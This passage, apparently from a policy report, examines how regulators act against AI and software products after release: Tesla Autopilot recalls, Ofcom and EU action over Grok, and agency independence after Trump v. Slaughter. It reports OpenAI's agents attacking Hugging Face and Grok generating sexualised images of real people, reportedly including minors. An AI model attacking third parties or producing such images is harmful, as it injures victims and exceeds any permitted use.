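| Grok's sexualised images | Late 2025 | January 2026: Ofcom opens an investigation | X limited the feature in January; the EU investigation has no outcome; a general EU ban applies from 2 December |
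| OpenAI agents' attack on Hugging Face | July 2026 | August to October 2026: EU requests for information | California sued on 16 November |

NHTSA began investigating Tesla's Autopilot after 11 crashes, the first in January 2018, in which Teslas using driver assistance hit vehicles at emergency scenes. In December 2023, Tesla recalled more than two million cars and sent them a software update with more warnings for inattentive drivers. That was 28 months after the investigation began and nearly six years after the first crash. Tesla didn't accept NHTSA's analysis but agreed to the recall.

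Intervening was difficult partly because Tesla told drivers to watch the road, so each crash could look like the driver's mistake. NHTSA had to show a pattern in which the car did too little to keep drivers attentive. In April 2024, after the recall, NHTSA opened a second inquiry into whether the update worked, because some updated cars had crashed and drivers could reverse part of the change.

A long investigation can also end without evidence of a serious danger. In July 2026, NHTSA closed a 2022 inquiry into unexpected braking in 695,000 Teslas because it had found little demonstrated hazard, according to Reuters' *U.S. closes 2022 probe into 695,000 Tesla vehicles over unexpected braking* (2026). Owners waited about four years for that answer, but ordering the cars off the road in 2022 would have done a lot of damage for little benefit.

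An investigation can require several earlier steps, as new complaints about Tesla's robotaxis show. On 23 September 2026, NHTSA received a petition, with three video links, alleging that the cars exceed speed limits in active school zones. On 9 October, it opened a file to decide whether to grant the petition. NHTSA's *Exceeds posted speed limits in active school zones* (2026) lists four reports, none from Tesla, and no crashes or injuries.

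The Grok case moved faster at first. From late 2025, users of the social network X could ask its chatbot Grok to undress people in photographs. The people shown included women, celebrities, politicians and reportedly minors (Privacy International's *Collateral Damage*). Vergnolle (2026), in *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU’s Digital Services Act*, puts the number of child sexual abuse images alone at no fewer than 23,000.

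Ofcom, the British communications regulator, opened an investigation into X in January. Indonesia Tribune's *Ofcom Investigates Elon Musk's X Over Grok AI Sexual Deepfakes* (2026) reports that Ofcom can fine X up to 10% of its worldwide revenue or £18 million, whichever is greater. X responded by promising consequences for anyone who used Grok to make illegal content, which put the responsibility on users. Within days of Ofcom's announcement, X also said it had limited Grok's ability to edit pictures of real people. Ofcom (2026) published an update on its investigation in October.

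The EU's DSA already required X to assess its risks every year. Vergnolle found that none of X's three reports mentioned Grok, although X had built the chatbot into its platform. One report rated the spread of child sexual abuse material as a "low risk item". The Commission's investigation still had no outcome on 3 December. Vergnolle considers the investigation an important test, because nobody seriously disputes that such images are illegal. If enforcement stalls in this case, it is unlikely to work better against disinformation or addictive design.

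In May 2026, EU lawmakers also agreed to ban AI systems that create sexual images of real people without consent, or child sexual abuse material. The ban took effect on 2 December. According to the Law Society of Ireland's *EU bodies agree ban on ‘nudification’ apps* (2026), it also covers systems sold without reasonable measures to prevent such use. This makes the authority's job easier because it can act against a company whose image generator lacks safeguards without first tracing pictures to victims. Fines can reach €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher (Jarovsky, *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today*, 2026).

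The day after the ban began, nine of the ten most popular "nudification" websites were still available in the EU (NewsIreland.EU's *EU bans AI ‘nudification’ but apps still online* (2026)). One day is too soon to judge a ban fairly, but a small operator outside Europe may ignore a European order. The Commission is therefore also approaching companies it can reach. It has asked Apple, Google and Meta how they stop such apps from spreading on their platforms (Benton's *The EU ban on sexualised AI deepfake apps takes effect* (2026)).

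California took the third route and sued OpenAI on 16 November 2026, about four months after the company's agents attacked Hugging Face. *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public by building AI without safeguards* (Los Angeles Times, 2026) reports the state's claim that the attack was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards. The state acted quickly compared with the Autopilot case, probably partly because the attack was already public and OpenAI had admitted it. But filing a lawsuit doesn't change how OpenAI works. The state still has to persuade a court that OpenAI should have foreseen the attack, which could take years.

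### Who can put pressure on the authority

Political pressure is easier to hide after release. When the law requires approval before release, a minister who wants to help a company has to get officials to sign a decision, and journalists or courts can later ask why they signed it. After release, the company benefits if officials do nothing, and an investigation can stall without anyone signing anything. An authority therefore needs staff who can't easily lose their jobs or their budget for opening an awkward case.

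In the United States, the FDA and NHTSA have never had much protection of this kind. Both belong to government departments, and the president can dismiss their heads. Congress gave more protection to commissions such as the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which acts against unfair and deceptive business practices. The president could dismiss an FTC commissioner only for inefficiency, neglect of duty or malfeasance.

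The Supreme Court ended that protection on 29 June 2026, when it ruled six to three in *Trump v. Slaughter* that the limit on dismissing FTC commissioners was unconstitutional. It overruled *Humphrey's Executor*, the 1935 case that had allowed the limit. The majority reasoned that the Constitution gives all executive power to the president, who must be able to remove anyone who uses it. The Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (2026) concludes that the president can probably now dismiss the members of dozens of similar bodies at will. On the same day, the Court upheld the protection for the Federal Reserve's governors because of its distinct history.

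Michigan Public's *Supreme Court cements Trump's power over agencies long considered independent* (2026) notes that the agencies affected by the ruling include those that protect people from unsafe toys and other products. The ruling changes little for X-ray software and cars. It matters more for chatbots, because the FTC is one of the few federal agencies that could act against a company for misleading people about its chatbot.

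The democratic argument for the majority's view is that voters can hold a president responsible for a bad decision about AI but can't vote out a commissioner. But a president who owes an AI company a favour, or wants one from it, now has a much easier way to stop a case against that company.

The Congressional Research Service lists other ways Congress can still limit the president's influence, such as taking powers away from the commissions, requiring a minimum number of members for any action, or requiring votes from both parties. The last two rules would also make it harder for a commission to act quickly, or at all. They would suit an authority that approves products before sale, because a deadlock would keep a product off the market, whereas a deadlock after release would leave it on sale.

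The ruling doesn't affect state officials. California's voters elect the state's attorney general separately from the governor, and the president can't dismiss either. State lawsuits may therefore become more important, unless Congress overrides the states' AI laws.

The EU faces a different problem because its AI Office is part of the Commission, which also proposes laws, promotes European industry and negotiates trade agreements. Soares reports that after the Commission announced an €890 million fine for Google under another digital law, President Trump accused the EU of "robbing" American companies and threatened that it would pay "a very big price". Most leading AI companies are American, so commissioners who consider fining one may also have to think about tariffs on European cars. An agency independent of the Commission wouldn't have to make that trade-off. Novelli and colleagues considered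 such an agency but preferred to combine it with a department inside the Commission, because each can offset the other's weaknesses.

The AI Act requires national authorities to use their powers independently and impartially, but their governments still set their budgets. An authority that has the right to investigate but can't afford computer scientists isn't independent in practice, because it has to rely on the company's explanation of its own product.

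### When intervention is easier after release

Release makes an authority's job easier in some respects. In the X-ray example, the FDA had ten relevant scans before launch, and two years later there were 8,000. If the agency can get the hospitals' records, it can measure the miss rate precisely and show that the portable scanner is the cause. A court is also more likely to support an order based on evidence of injured patients than one based on suspicion.

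The fuller evidence available after release can also protect companies. NHTSA had several years of driving data when it closed its inquiry into unexpected braking. A reviewer who had noticed the same behaviour before launch could only have guessed how dangerous it was and might have kept the cars off the road.

Software corrections can also reach everyone very quickly. Once Tesla agreed to the Autopilot recall, it could send the update over the internet, whereas replacing a mechanical part in two million cars would have taken many months. X could change Grok for all its users at once. Most of the delay for a hosted product therefore comes before the correction, while the authority gathers evidence and the company decides whether to cooperate.

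However, a company can also use an update to remove a safeguard as quickly as it added one, and people outside the company may not notice. An authority that accepts an update as a remedy should therefore test it and keep testing later versions, which takes staff. NHTSA had to open a second inquiry into Autopilot to find out whether the first remedy had worked.

Public attention can also push a company to act sooner than an authority can. X limited Grok within weeks of the first widespread reports, long before any regulator had ruled. This works when the harm is shocking and easy to see. It wouldn't have helped the patients in the X-ray example, because no newspaper would have known about them.

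### Which obstacles law or money could remove

| Obstacle | Could law or money remove it? | How |
|---|---|---|
| The authority has to prove fault | Mostly | Permission that expires, or a short suspension on reasonable suspicion |
| The company holds the data | Mostly | A duty to keep and share records, and staff who can analyse them |
| Users depend on the product | Partly | Staged release, and a duty on hospitals to keep a way of working without it |
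| Several parties share the blame | Partly | Make one party responsible for the correction, whoever was at fault |
| The company can appeal | The delay, but not the right itself | Keep orders in force during the appeal, and set deadlines for courts |
| The product changes during the inquiry | Mostly | A duty to keep old versions |
| Politicians can apply pressure | Partly | Secure budgets and published reasons for closing a case; the US Constitution now limits protection from dismissal |
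| People have downloaded copies | No | Only a decision before release can prevent this |
| People have already suffered harm | No | Compensation, which can't undo a death |

Keeping old versions of X-ray software would cost a company little more than storage space, and it would let investigators test the version that a particular patient's hospital was using. It would also be practical to require the company that controls the software to fix it first and argue later about whether the hospital should share the cost.

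Changing the burden of proof would have greater drawbacks. Suppose an authority could suspend any product it thought at least 30% likely to have a serious fault. If its estimates were accurate, seven in ten of the products that only just met this threshold would have no serious fault. That may be acceptable for a new chatbot feature that creates pictures of real people, because users lose little if it is unavailable for a month. For software that hospitals use to find emergencies, the authority would need a narrower power, such as suspending its use with one type of scanner while the company collects more scans.
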